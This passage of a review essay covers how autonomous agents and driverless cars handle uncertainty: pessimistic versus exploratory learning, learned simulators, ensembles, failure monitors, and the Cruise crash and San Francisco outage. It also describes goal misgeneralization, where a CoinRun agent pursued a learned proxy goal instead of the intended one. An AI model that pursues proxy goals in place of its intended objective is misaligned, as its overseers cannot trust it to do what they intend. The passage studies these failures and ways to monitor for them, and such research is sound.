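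On one such dataset, collected with a middling hopper policy, NEUBAY scored 54.2 and the best conservative method scored 110.8. Adding an uncertainty penalty raised NEUBAY's score to 105.8. But in the maze, even a very small penalty cut its average score from 43.2 to 5.0 on the four tasks it could solve. Heavy penalties also made results significantly worse on six of eight low-quality datasets. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by checking performance in the true environment. This is common practice, but a car manufacturer could do it only by testing on real roads.

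These results support exploration most strongly where the recorded behaviour is poor. The support is probably weaker for human driving logs, because most drivers are competent and do similar things. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest that designers can restore the uncertainty penalty in safety-critical domains.

### Exploring along the edge of the data

An agent might explore without going far from what it knows. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compare this to a newly licensed driver cautiously testing how a car handles. They train the exploratory behaviour entirely in a simulator, then freeze the policy before deployment so that engineers can test exactly what the agent will do. The data the agent collects go into a later round of training.

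The method needs a map, U(s), of how uncertain the simulator is in each state s. The designer picks a moderate level, U_mid, where observations are informative but the agent can still recover. Simply rewarding the agent for being at that level fails, because the agent finds one such spot and parks there. Roknilamouki and colleagues instead reward movement, adding two terms to the ordinary task reward:

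α(s) × (movement up the uncertainty slope) + β(s) × (movement along the contour).

The weight α is positive below U_mid and negative above it, so the first term draws the agent towards the contour from either side. The weight β is largest on the contour itself, so the second term rewards the agent for travelling along it. The second term is needed because U doesn't change along the contour, so a reward for climbing or descending adds up to zero there.

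The main theorem limits how much time the best policy can spend away from the contour. Suppose leaving the contour brings no extra task reward, and some policy can travel along it at 90% of the highest possible rate. If we ignore small errors from the step size, the best policy could still spend up to 22% of its time at least 0.5 units of uncertainty from the target. The theorem treats both sides of the contour alike, so all of that time could be on the dangerous side. It therefore guarantees exploration near a chosen level of uncertainty, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

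The only test was a two-dimensional navigation task, in which a point had to reach a goal in a space that included regions where the simulator was unreliable. The policy circled the edge of these regions and headed for the goal near the end of the episode, with a low rate of unsafe moves. Agents rewarded for position alone stayed in one small part of the edge. Roknilamouki and colleagues wrote the uncertainty map by hand, so the experiment did not test whether a machine could learn a good enough map. A driverless car's situation has far more than two dimensions, and they warn that with more than two the agent might circle a single loop and miss most of the edge.

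### Exploring with a known policy in reserve

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee. Its agent, SOOPER, starts with a safe but mediocre "prior policy", which engineers can train pessimistically on recorded data or in a simulator. SOOPER tries out a better policy in the real world and hands control to the prior policy before the risk becomes too great.

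The agent has a limit on total harm in each episode. Before each action, it adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if it takes the action and the prior policy then drives for the rest of the episode. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the agent's world-model is uncertain. Suppose the limit is 10 and the harm so far is 4. If the estimate is 5, the total is 9 and the new policy may act. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the prior policy takes over.

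The new policy learns inside that world-model, where a crash does no harm. It earns a bonus for visiting states the model is unsure about. An imagined episode ends whenever the prior policy would have to step in, and the agent then receives a low estimate of what the prior policy would have earned. The agent therefore looks for actions that earn more reward and are safe enough for it to keep control. SOOPER combines optimistic assumptions about the possible gain from a new action with pessimistic ones about the harm.

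Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its budget in every episode. They also prove that its total shortfall from the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proofs assume that the prior policy is safe, that the world changes smoothly with the agent's actions, and that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. The budget limits expected cost, so if a collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, the agent can stay within budget while crashing, on average, once every hundred episodes.

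In five simulated tasks whose physics differed from the prior policy's training conditions, SOOPER was the only one of four methods to stay within the cost limit every time. Wendl and colleagues then ran it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within its cost limit throughout and eventually earned roughly twice the prior policy's reward. This is good evidence that a machine can learn cautiously in the physical world, but the test used a small track where the car could start again after each attempt.

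### Practising rare events before deployment

Car manufacturers can avoid much of this danger by making rare events familiar to a car before it meets them on the road. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that safety-critical events are so rare in driving that deep learning struggles to make cars safe. Manufacturers now supply the missing cases with learned simulators, which are world-models that generate what a car's sensors would record in response to a policy's actions.

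Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo's engineers can type a description of a scene and get matching camera images and lidar (laser distance) readings. Their examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. They can also replay a real drive with a different decision, or convert ordinary dashcam footage into what Waymo's own sensors would have recorded. An entire fleet could then practise on one person's video of a burst water main. Waymo shows that such scenes can look convincing but does not report how much the practice improves safety.

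*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from a team at the Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi, explains how to teach a simulator about crashes. Fleet recordings contain very few, and a simulator trained only on good driving may predict a safe outcome for a dangerous action. The team therefore added crashes and near-crashes from conventional simulators, where they disturbed either the car's own driving or a vehicle placed next to it. They also used a video generator to add new hazards to 10,000 real driving clips, then removed implausible results by hand. The team uses the simulator to test and train driving policies. It evaluated a policy trained this way on 1,000 scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, but a benchmark score can't show whether the simulator predicts a rare crash correctly.

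Goff and colleagues, at the driver-assistance company comma.ai, went further and put a policy trained in a learned simulator into a real product. Their simulator learned from 400,000 one-minute recordings. During training, a companion model has access to how the real drive ended, so the policy can learn from it how to get back on course after a mistake. The policy learned ordinary skills such as lane keeping and lane changing. But when the researchers set the simulator to move the car half a metre sideways, the generated images showed a smaller shift. The policy's mistakes may therefore have milder effects in the simulator than they would on a road.

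Other road results are still limited. *X-World 1.6* (2026) reports that its training system has run from start to finish and that the company's own road testers noticed better driving, but it gives no figures. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) found that a simulator with a high realism score may still be a poor place to train a policy, so realistic traffic alone is not enough.

Choosing what to practise is also difficult. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* that engineers can't write enough dangerous scenes by hand, while programs that search for crashes often produce unrealistic behaviour. Their method learns to turn ordinary traffic scenes into realistic dangerous ones. *ScenePilot* (2026) warns that relying heavily on extremely hostile scenes can make normal driving worse. It aims for scenes near the limits of both what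 is physically possible and what the car can handle.

### Learning from danger without forgetting how to drive

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, measured how much damage such training can do. They ran an existing driving policy in 1,708 simulated city scenarios, and it collided or left the drivable area in 244. They then compared two ways of learning from failures like these.

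Guan and Li left the original policy unchanged and trained a small addition to correct its output, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning changed the whole network. They call a state feasible if the original policy would stay safe from there indefinitely, and recoverable if it is not feasible but some sequence of actions leads safely back to a feasible state. The addition acts only in recoverable states, so the original policy resumes control once the car is in a feasible state again.

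| | Unsafe scenarios made safe (of 244) | Safe scenarios made unsafe (of 1,464) | Unsafe scenarios afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 111 | 593 | 726 |
| Corrections in recoverable states only | 117 | 13 | 140 |

The two methods repaired almost the same number of failures, but ordinary training also introduced so many new ones that the total nearly tripled. Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, which is the share of the original failures their method repaired. After counting the 13 new failures it introduced, the net reduction is 43%.

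One example also suggests that stopping may not always be a good fallback. A car was slowing for a red light when a vehicle from the side moved into its path. The original policy braked harder and crashed. The corrected policy sped up slightly in three short bursts and got through with about half a metre to spare. The other vehicle followed a recorded path and couldn't react, so braking might have worked on a real road. Still, a car that had practised only stopping would have had no better response than to brake.

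Guan and Li prove that the corrected car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a feasible or recoverable state. The proof assumes perfect knowledge of which states those are. In the experiments, neural networks estimated them from simulated drives of limited length, and more than half of the original failures remained. The paper adds a way to learn from dangerous situations while keeping existing skills, but the method doesn't help a car that can no longer recover.

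### What a pessimist can accept

A pessimist can accept most of this evidence, because nearly all the exploration happened where mistakes did little harm. Cohen's adversarial training already lets an agent try terrible actions inside a hostile world-model. SOOPER depends on a pessimistic estimate of harm, and engineers may train its prior policy pessimistically too. A manufacturer could let its cars crash a million times in simulation and still have them assume the worst when they approach a real barrier.

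Pessimists object to maximising expected return when someone could get hurt. In the slot-machine example, trying the second arm gained about ten payouts on average. If that arm also had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the agent would still try it unless the penalty for a disaster was more than about 1,000 payouts. A thousand agents making this choice would cause about ten disasters. A Bayesian can reply that the designer should set a higher penalty. This is a good answer for known harms such as collisions, but a weaker one for harms that nobody thought to penalise, and remembering the outcome of a trial doesn't help if the first one is fatal.

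Simulators have a similar gap. A general video model can generate things that no car in the fleet has encountered, such as an elephant, but someone still has to ask for them. Even then, the simulator may predict the wrong consequence. For example, it could put solid ground behind every street barrier because few of its training videos show a trench.

Better simulators may not settle the disagreement over whether simulated practice makes a pessimistic agent safer. Practice on generated scenes makes the predictions of the models in an ensemble agree, so the agent becomes less cautious in the real versions of those scenes. The simulator's designers want this if the simulator is right, but if it is wrong, the agent has lost the uncertainty that would have protected it. Engineers can compare a simulator's predictions with real driving, but rare events are the hardest to check this way because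 there are few real examples.

People also disagree about how much an agent should keep learning after deployment. Simulation can prepare a car for many situations that arise in traffic, where refusing to act may be dangerous. Deliberately creating a new situation on a public street in order to learn from it is harder to justify, because the people nearby bear the risk and other cars get most of the benefit. The case is stronger for a machine with poor training data, as a care robot may have, but the people it would learn on are also easier to injure. SOOPER's guarantees do not yet cover this kind of learning, because they assume that the agent starts afresh after each episode. Wendl and colleagues list learning from one continuous run, without resets, as an open problem.

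## Can an agent tell that a situation is unfamiliar?

Pessimism, asking for help and SOOPER's cautious exploration all depend on the agent's estimate of how much it doesn't know. If a driverless car's estimate is too low when it approaches a trench, the car drives into the trench, even if its rule for using the estimate is very cautious.

The theory mostly assumes a perfect measure, but a real machine has to make do with whatever its neural networks can provide.

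### What counts as new

Whether a situation is unfamiliar depends on which features a car compares. Every camera image shows a new arrangement of clouds, shadows and parked cars, so a car that asked for help at every new image would never start a trip. A car that compared only its speed, the weather and the type of road would treat the closed street with the van and the barrier as an ordinary dry city street.

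A driverless car may register both a child running into the road and a plastic bag blowing across it as new objects of similar size and speed. It can drive over the bag but must brake hard for the child. Comparing outlines and movement might separate the two, but an engineer who picks those features already knows what matters in this case, and the car needs its detector most in cases nobody has thought about. Plaut considers it an open question whether standard novelty detectors in effect measure distances in a suitable description of the situation.

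Novelty is also different from danger. A lorry with a forest painted on its side is new but harmless, and black ice is dangerous even when it is familiar. In an earlier study of trajectory prediction, a measure of how unusual a scene was could detect new kinds of scene, but a monitor trained on past errors predicted errors better. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) cite that result in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* and find a similar pattern in their own tests.

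Any detector also needs a threshold for raising the alarm. If a car checks its surroundings once a second and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks, it will request help 36 times an hour on familiar roads. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the car then misses more of the situations in which it should request help.

### Ensembles and dropout

Engineers most often estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble of neural networks. Each network starts from different random settings and often trains on a reshuffled or resampled copy of the data. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer where data are plentiful, but where there are none, their answers depend partly on the random starting settings and so tend to differ.

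Dropout produces a similar spread of answers from a single network. At each training step, the computer switches off random units in the network, which stops it from relying too much on any of them. Engineers normally leave every unit on after training. If they instead keep switching off random units and run the same image through the network 20 times, they get 20 slightly different answers and can measure how much these vary.

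Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) used both methods to help a simulated agent avoid pedestrians in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*. Networks predicted the chance of a collision for each possible movement, and the agent was wary of movements whose predictions varied. It kept away from pedestrians who behaved in ways it had not seen in training, and acted more safely than an agent that ignored its uncertainty.

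The networks can also all make the same mistake, because they learn from the same data and usually share a design and training method. Suppose that all the flat things on the road in a car's training data were harmless, such as leaves, paint and puddles. Five networks with different random starting points may all learn that flat things are safe, and then agree that it is safe to drive over a tarpaulin stretched across a trench. The spread of their predictions measures how much the random starting point matters, which is only part of the uncertainty.

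### Three models and three paths

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used an ensemble to choose a car's path as well as to raise an alarm. Each network learns from recordings of an expert driver. It then scores a possible path by the logarithm of how likely the expert would be to take it, so scores closer to zero are better. (A second term, left out here, favours paths that lead to the destination.)

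Suppose three such models score three paths for the car at the barrier:

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the gap | −1 | −1 | −7 | −3 | −7 |
| Over the pavement | −8 | −6 | −1 | −5 | −8 |
| Reverse | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

A car that used only model 1 or model 2 would drive through the gap, and one that used only model 3 would mount the pavement. A car that averages the scores drives through the gap, because −3 is higher than −4. A car that chooses the path with the highest worst score reverses, although no model rates reversing highest.

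Averaging logarithms is more cautious than it looks. If model 3's value for the gap had been −13, the gap's average would have dropped to −5 and the averaging car would have reversed too. If the car had averaged the probabilities themselves, it would still have chosen the gap, with an average of about 0.25 against 0.02 for reversing, because a near-zero probability from one model can lower the average only by that model's share.

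Filos and colleagues use the variance of a path's scores as the alarm. In the table, the variance is 8 for the gap and 0 for reversing. Only the chosen path's variance is checked, so the alarm doesn't sound for the pessimistic car, which has chosen to reverse because the models agree about that path.

### Robust imitative planning on unfamiliar roads

Filos and colleagues called this method robust imitative planning. To test it, they built CARNOVEL, a set of scenes in the driving simulator CARLA. Every method learned from a simulated autopilot in one town and then had to drive through kinds of places the town lacked, such as hills and roundabouts. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the car reached its destination without an infraction. The optimistic version rated each path by its best score.

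| Scenes | One model | Optimistic | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74.3 | 68.6 | 84.3 | 87.1 |
| Busy town | 47.1 | 50.9 | 64.5 | 62.7 |
| Hills | 70.0 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 87.5 |
| Roundabouts | 20.0 | 6.0 | 38.0 | 42.0 |

Taking account of disagreement clearly helped. The evidence that pessimism itself helped is weaker, because the worst-case planner beat the averaging planner in only two of the four groups, and the differences were small compared with the margins of error. The use of logarithms may explain this, since a path that one model gives a very low probability is nearly ruled out under either rule.

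Even the best planner failed 58% of the roundabout trials. In the busy town, a competing method that read the state of the scene directly from the simulator did as well as either version (65.5%). The single-model method had earlier solved CARLA's standard challenge almost perfectly, but that challenge allows training on the kinds of scenario used in the test.

Filos and colleagues also checked whether the uncertainty measures gave early enough warning of a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and looked at the method's uncertainty four seconds beforehand. The ensemble's variance gave useful warning, but the single model's score did not.

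Detecting an unfamiliar scene doesn't give the car a better path, and the planner sometimes failed to recover even after detecting one. Filos and colleagues made a second version, AdaRIP, which collects a demonstration from an expert driver when the variance passes a threshold, then updates its models. The simulator's autopilot served as the expert. Success rates in the hardest scenes rose with the number of demonstrations, but the researchers warn that the method needs many of them and that the models can lose what they learned earlier.

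They also tried a planner that chose from 64 stock paths. It ran 20 times faster and did just as well in familiar scenes, but was no use in unfamiliar ones. A worst-case rule can only pick the best of the paths it considers, and the stock paths all came from ordinary driving.

### Monitors and checks in current driving research

Today's driving models are far more capable, but they still perform worse in unfamiliar scenes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) cites results from Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark that pairs ordinary routes with unusual versions of them. Seven driving models performed an average of 16.3% worse on the unusual versions. BevAD, one of the stronger models, completed 83.3% of the ordinary routes and 68.7% of the unusual ones. SimLingo, another of the stronger models, completed 79.3% and 55.0%.

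Some researchers still use ensembles. *AutoAgent0* mentions SODA-MPC, a 2025 planner that switches to a safer controller when a calibrated measure of ensemble disagreement is high. But in much recent work, researchers either train a separate monitor to predict failures or check each proposed path against rules.

Advani and colleagues tested monitors on two driving systems. LaneSegNet draws a map of nearby lanes from camera images, and VAD plans the car's path. Each monitor's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

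A LaneSegNet map counted as a failure if its matched lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. The best monitor that measured only novelty, based on how unusual the network's internal activity was, scored 0.729. A monitor trained on labelled failures, using the same kind of internal activity, scored 0.780. One that used only the finished map scored 0.825, and adding the internal activity did not clearly improve its score.

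VAD gave a similar result. A monitor of its internal activity scored 0.868, and one that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. This comparison is partly circular, because Advani and colleagues defined failure by how far the planned path was from the real one. They repeated it with failures that can't be detected from the path alone, such as touching the road's edge or coming too close to another road user. Access to the internal activity still made no clear difference.

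A score of 0.825 is useful but far from enough to ensure safety. When Advani and colleagues discarded the 20% of frames that the map monitor rated riskiest, about 33% of the remaining frames were still failures. The monitors were also trained and tested on the same datasets, so their scores measure how well they predict everyday errors. Further tests would be needed to find out how they handle a kind of failure that nobody has labelled.

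*INSIGHT* (2025) tested ways for a robot arm to decide that it needs help. In familiar conditions, a detector trained on labelled examples was right about 80% of the time, while thresholds on the robot's own uncertainty about its next action were right only about half the time. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which also studied robot arms, one detector scored 0.976 on a task when its training had included that task and 0.761 when it had not. The steadiest detector scored at least 0.943 on every unseen task. So a trained detector can work on new tasks, but a high score on familiar tasks doesn't guarantee that it will.

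*AutoAgent0* instead adds checks around an existing driving model. A separate detector looks for people and objects that the driving model may have missed. Fixed rules then check whether each proposed path avoids collisions, stays in the drivable area, keeps to its lane and makes progress. If every path fails, a vision-language model picks a manoeuvre from a short library, which includes braking, creeping forward, going round an obstacle and reversing. The same rules test each attempt, and the vision-language model keeps revising until one passes.

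The checks test whether the car's path would hit something, rather than whether the scene is unfamiliar. A fallen tree and a stray cow can both be new to the driving model, but the car only has to detect that something solid is in the way. The checks improved all three driving models the researchers tried them on and nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. In some cases, the car avoided a collision by stopping, because no manoeuvre in the library passed the rules.

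The checks can also miss hazards. For the Fail2Drive tests, the researchers trained extra modules to detect pedestrians and stationary obstacles, so part of the gain came from better perception of hazards they had already anticipated. A rule about solid objects would not detect a trench under a tarpaulin. If the library has no suitable manoeuvre, the car has the same problem as the planner with 64 stock paths.

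### The moved coin

In all these tests, the whole scene looked different or something large stood in the road. The problem can be subtler, as in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to jump over gaps and avoid enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the coin was moved to random places, the trained agent ran past it to the end of the level. The agent had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin. Training with the coin in more varied places made the failure less common.

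An agent that noticed the misplaced coin could ask what it was supposed to do. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave the agent a mentor, a second agent trained with the coin in random places, and compared ways of deciding when to consult it. Under some methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure of its next move. Others used Deep SVDD, an established anomaly detector that learns what normal observations look like, applied either to the raw image or to the agent's internal representation of it.

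Every method did better than never asking for help. But the methods based on the agent's uncertainty mostly asked at the far right wall, after the agent had missed the coin. Asking at random, with a fixed chance at every step, clearly did better than the uncertainty-based methods and about as well as Deep SVDD.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more helpers directly on the levels with moved coins, which a real designer couldn't do. The helper that received the raw image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The helper that received only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. The researchers concluded that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all. Going right had been enough to earn the reward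 in training, so the agent could succeed without keeping track of the coin.

Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026) extended these tests in work that Plaut reports. In their version, the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks. An ensemble and both forms of Deep SVDD failed to beat a baseline of choosing at random, at the start of each level, whether to call the mentor. Two simple rules did beat it: asking when the agent's preferred action had a low probability, and asking with a fixed chance at every step.

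The second rule doesn't depend on the scene and is essentially the random asking that did so well in the earlier study. It works because the longer an attempt lasts, the more likely the agent is to ask. With a 1% chance of asking at each step, an agent that finishes in 30 steps has a 26% chance of asking, while one that is still wandering after 300 steps has a 95% chance of having asked. Plaut points out that the rule is sensible only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall had been deadly, the agent would often have asked too late.

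The ensemble's failure fits the tarpaulin example. If the coin is always beside the wall, "get the coin" and "go to the wall" earn the same reward in every training level. Ten networks could all learn to go to the wall, because that is easier to learn, and their outputs would then differ little when someone moves the coin. The care robot could fail in the same way. If every lift in its training began with a woman sitting in a chair, its network may not have learned to represent her posture.

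### Probabilities that rank well and mislead

Low confidence in the preferred action was one of the two signals that worked in CoinRun, and a similar signal works for language models. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each letter and picks the most likely one. The model is calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability are right 80% of the time.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 models fine-tuned for conversation. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers were consistently miscalibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. But models that did well on the questions tended to assign lower probabilities to wrong answers than to right ones, and this tendency was stronger in more accurate models. Plaut adds that models are well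 calibrated before chat training, so the training seems to distort the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

Plaut illustrates the difference with an imaginary model that gives all its right answers a probability of 0.9 and all its wrong answers 0.8. If the model declined to answer whenever the probability was below 0.85, it would never give a wrong answer. Yet its probabilities would still be inaccurate, because answers given 0.8 should be wrong 20% of the time but are always wrong.

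A good ranking may be enough for an agent that only has to decide when to ask. Plaut and colleagues showed that they could choose a useful threshold with a small set of labelled questions. Cohen and Hutter's kind of pessimism also requires accurate probabilities, because the agent has to know whether a hypothesis has a probability of 3% or 0.03%. A miscalibrated model could rank its hypotheses correctly and still leave the dangerous one out of the set it considers.

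Unlike a model answering multiple-choice questions, an agent at work first has to notice that there is a question to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trained language-model agents with a reward for asking about real gaps in their instructions and avoiding needless questions. Their judgement improved on new tasks. Training on database queries also improved their judgement in software engineering, and vice versa. *HiL-Bench* takes this as evidence of a general skill, but both fields involve code, so we don't yet know whether the skill would extend to a kitchen or a road.

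### Learning to be cautious

A detector is most useful if the agent can act sensibly on its output without a programmer specifying what is safe. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ensemble and a pessimistic rule together make this possible.

In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven buttons. Ten of them stand for the digits, and pressing one earns 1 point if it is correct and nothing otherwise. The eleventh always earns 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees pictures of clothes or letters. Pressing the eleventh button would be the cautious response, though nobody has told the agent so. A single network that picks the button with the highest predicted reward presses the eleventh for less than 2% of the clothes.

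The researchers trained 2,000 networks to predict the reward for each button. Their algorithm then builds a policy over 100 rounds. In each round it draws N of the networks, averages the k lowest valuations of the current policy, and shifts the policy towards buttons that do better under that average. With k = 1 and N = 20, the algorithm uses only the lowest of 20 valuations, while k = 10 and N = 10 gives an ordinary average. Designers can thus choose how pessimistic the policy is without a single odd network out of 2,000 determining every choice.

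When the algorithm built a separate policy for each new image, the most pessimistic agent pressed the eleventh button for 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters. When it didn't press the button for a letter, its choice was mostly reasonable, such as 0 for "o" or 5 for "s". When one policy had to cover all the new images, the rates fell to 29% for clothes and 6% for letters, because the algorithm then picked the networks that were worst for the whole collection rather than for each image. On familiar digits, the pessimistic agent pressed the button less than 2% of the time and stayed at least about 97% accurate.

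Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) explained in an earlier version of the paper why the networks make the same prediction for the eleventh button. Its reward never varies, so every network learns to ignore the image and predict 0.25. For the other buttons, the networks have to use the image, and their predictions differ when it shows a boot.

The next tasks made caution harder to find. One had no eleventh button. Button a, numbered from 0 to 9, earned a + 1 points if correct and lost (a + 2)/9 if wrong. Pressing button 9 could win 10 points or lose 1.22, while pressing button 0 could win 1 or lose 0.22. A blind guess would lose 0.1 points on average with any button, but the lower buttons risked a smaller loss. The pessimistic agents chose lower buttons when they saw clothes. In another task, the help button earned a little when a signal showed that help was available and lost 1.22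 points when it wasn't. The pessimistic agents often pressed it when help was available but never when it wasn't.

The last task was a small driving game. The car earned a point for each space it moved forward and lost points for leaving the road or hitting obstacles, losing more at higher speeds. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. When the researchers put them on the road, agents that used the average of their networks' predictions kept driving at nearly full speed. The pessimistic agents slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, because some of their networks predicted that an obstacle on the road would do as much harm as one beside it.

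Caution emerged without any rule about what was safe in a particular task, but it depended on what the networks had learned. With only 1% of the digits and slightly noisy rewards, pessimism produced no caution, because the networks hadn't learned that the eleventh button was reliable. Caution was strongest with 10% of the digits and somewhat weaker with all of them. The method also assumes that the agent knows exactly how its actions will move it through the world and is unsure only about the rewards. The current version needs a separate entry for every possible state, so it can't handle a real street.

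### Large changes and small ones

Ensembles and similar methods are best at detecting unfamiliar situations when the whole scene changes and the networks have no shared rule to apply. Pictures of clothes are an easy case for networks trained on digits. Roundabouts are harder for a car that wasn't trained on them, because it can recognise that the road is unfamiliar and still not know how to drive round it.

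The methods do worst when one small feature changes the meaning of a scene that otherwise looks ordinary. The moved coin is the clearest example. On a real road, the feature could be a road worker's hand signal or a missing manhole cover. If training never rewarded the network for tracking that feature, using more copies of the network may not help. A detector that works from the raw image has access to the feature, but must pick it out from thousands of irrelevant differences. No detector can pick up what the sensors miss, such as a broken hip.

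These failures affect both pessimism and asking for help. When all the networks wrongly agree that an action is safe, a pessimistic agent has no predicted bad outcome to avoid, and an agent that asks for help has no reason to call its mentor, however good the mentor is. Pessimism does have one advantage when the networks disagree about only some options, because it can steer the car towards the others without anyone having to set an alarm threshold.

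Designers can make a shared mistake less likely by using sources of evidence that fail in different ways, such as a second type of sensor or a separate collision check. An ensemble includes the hypothesis that a tarpaulin hides a hole only if one of its networks happens to learn it. Cohen's adversary would search for such a hypothesis, but it might not find one either.

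## What driverless cars show about caution

Driverless cars already carry passengers in several American cities, so their records provide evidence about two assumptions behind the case for caution. One is that the cautious action, usually stopping or pulling over, is safe. The other is that someone will answer when a car asks for help. None of these cars runs Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. Much of their caution comes from rules that engineers wrote about when to slow down, stop or call a person, so a failure of those rules isn't direct evidence against pessimism. But a pessimistic car would rely on the same places to stop and the same people to call.

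### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. A Nissan with a human driver and an empty driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, were approaching her side by side. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran her over, stopped, and then moved off again with her underneath. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to report on the crash and published the report with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024).

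Exponent found that the driverless car had perceived the scene well until the Nissan hit the woman. It had tracked her for 35 seconds and correctly classified her as a pedestrian. When she paused in front of the Nissan, the paths the car predicted for her and the Nissan began to meet. But its planning software checked only whether either of them would cross the driverless car's path, not whether the Nissan might hit her.

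After that impact, the car tracked her only intermittently. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The car sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before contact, because it detected something in the road ahead. It hit her at 30 km/h. Exponent calculated that the car would just have avoided her if it had sent a braking command when she landed, but that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

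The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to move to the outermost lane and stop there after a side impact. The software determined the type of impact using tracking data from just before contact, when the lidar sensors could detect only one of her legs, raised and bent towards the neighbouring lane. It therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it set off again to find an acceptable place to stop.

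After being still for about a twentieth of a second, the car dragged the woman about six metres, at up to 12 km/h, before a mismatch between its wheel speeds made it stop. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent analysis of the same evidence, Koopman (2024) points out that it might otherwise have gone on for 30 metres. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of failing to tell regulators about the dragging.

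A car that stops in traffic may cause another crash, so engineers program cars to pull over. Koopman suggests that Cruise also had a reason to make its cars clear the lane quickly, because people had criticised it for cars that blocked streets. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, and that it stay still until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone who might be underneath.

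A pessimistic agent could arrive at the same behaviour without a special rule. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for blocking traffic if it stays in the lane, whatever has happened. If it pulls over, it loses nothing after a side impact but 1,000 points if someone is under the car. If there is a 1% chance that someone is under the car, pulling over loses 10 points on average, so even an agent that minimises its average loss stays in the lane. Below one chance in 1,000, that agent pulls over, while a pessimistic agent stays as long as it still treats it as plausible that someone is under the car.

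The Cruise car had just hit something it couldn't identify and had lost track of a pedestrian a few metres away. Even without pessimism, a chance of 1% or more seems reasonable in those circumstances. The software instead treated one explanation of the collision as certain, which is a more basic mistake than a lack of pessimism.

The crash also fits the distinction between presented and provoked novelty. The Nissan presented the car with an unfamiliar situation, and the car provoked another by moving again after running over a pedestrian. According to Cruise, this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, so the fleet's records contained no precedent for that movement. An agent that respected precedent would have stayed still, but only if its world-models could represent a person under the car. This car's software failed to classify or track the pedestrian there, even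 though her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks in the city, where Waymo operated about 1,000 robotaxis. Many of them stopped and waited, blocking traffic.

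Waymo's cars were already designed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asked a remote worker to confirm that it should go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but many requests for confirmation came at once. The resulting backlog delayed the answers, which added to congestion. Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

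The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, reported from a later city hearing that the cars had few problems in the early stages. By evening, they were encountering more dark junctions and sending more requests for checks. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because each car did something sensible, and a remote worker would probably have answered within seconds if only one had stopped to check.

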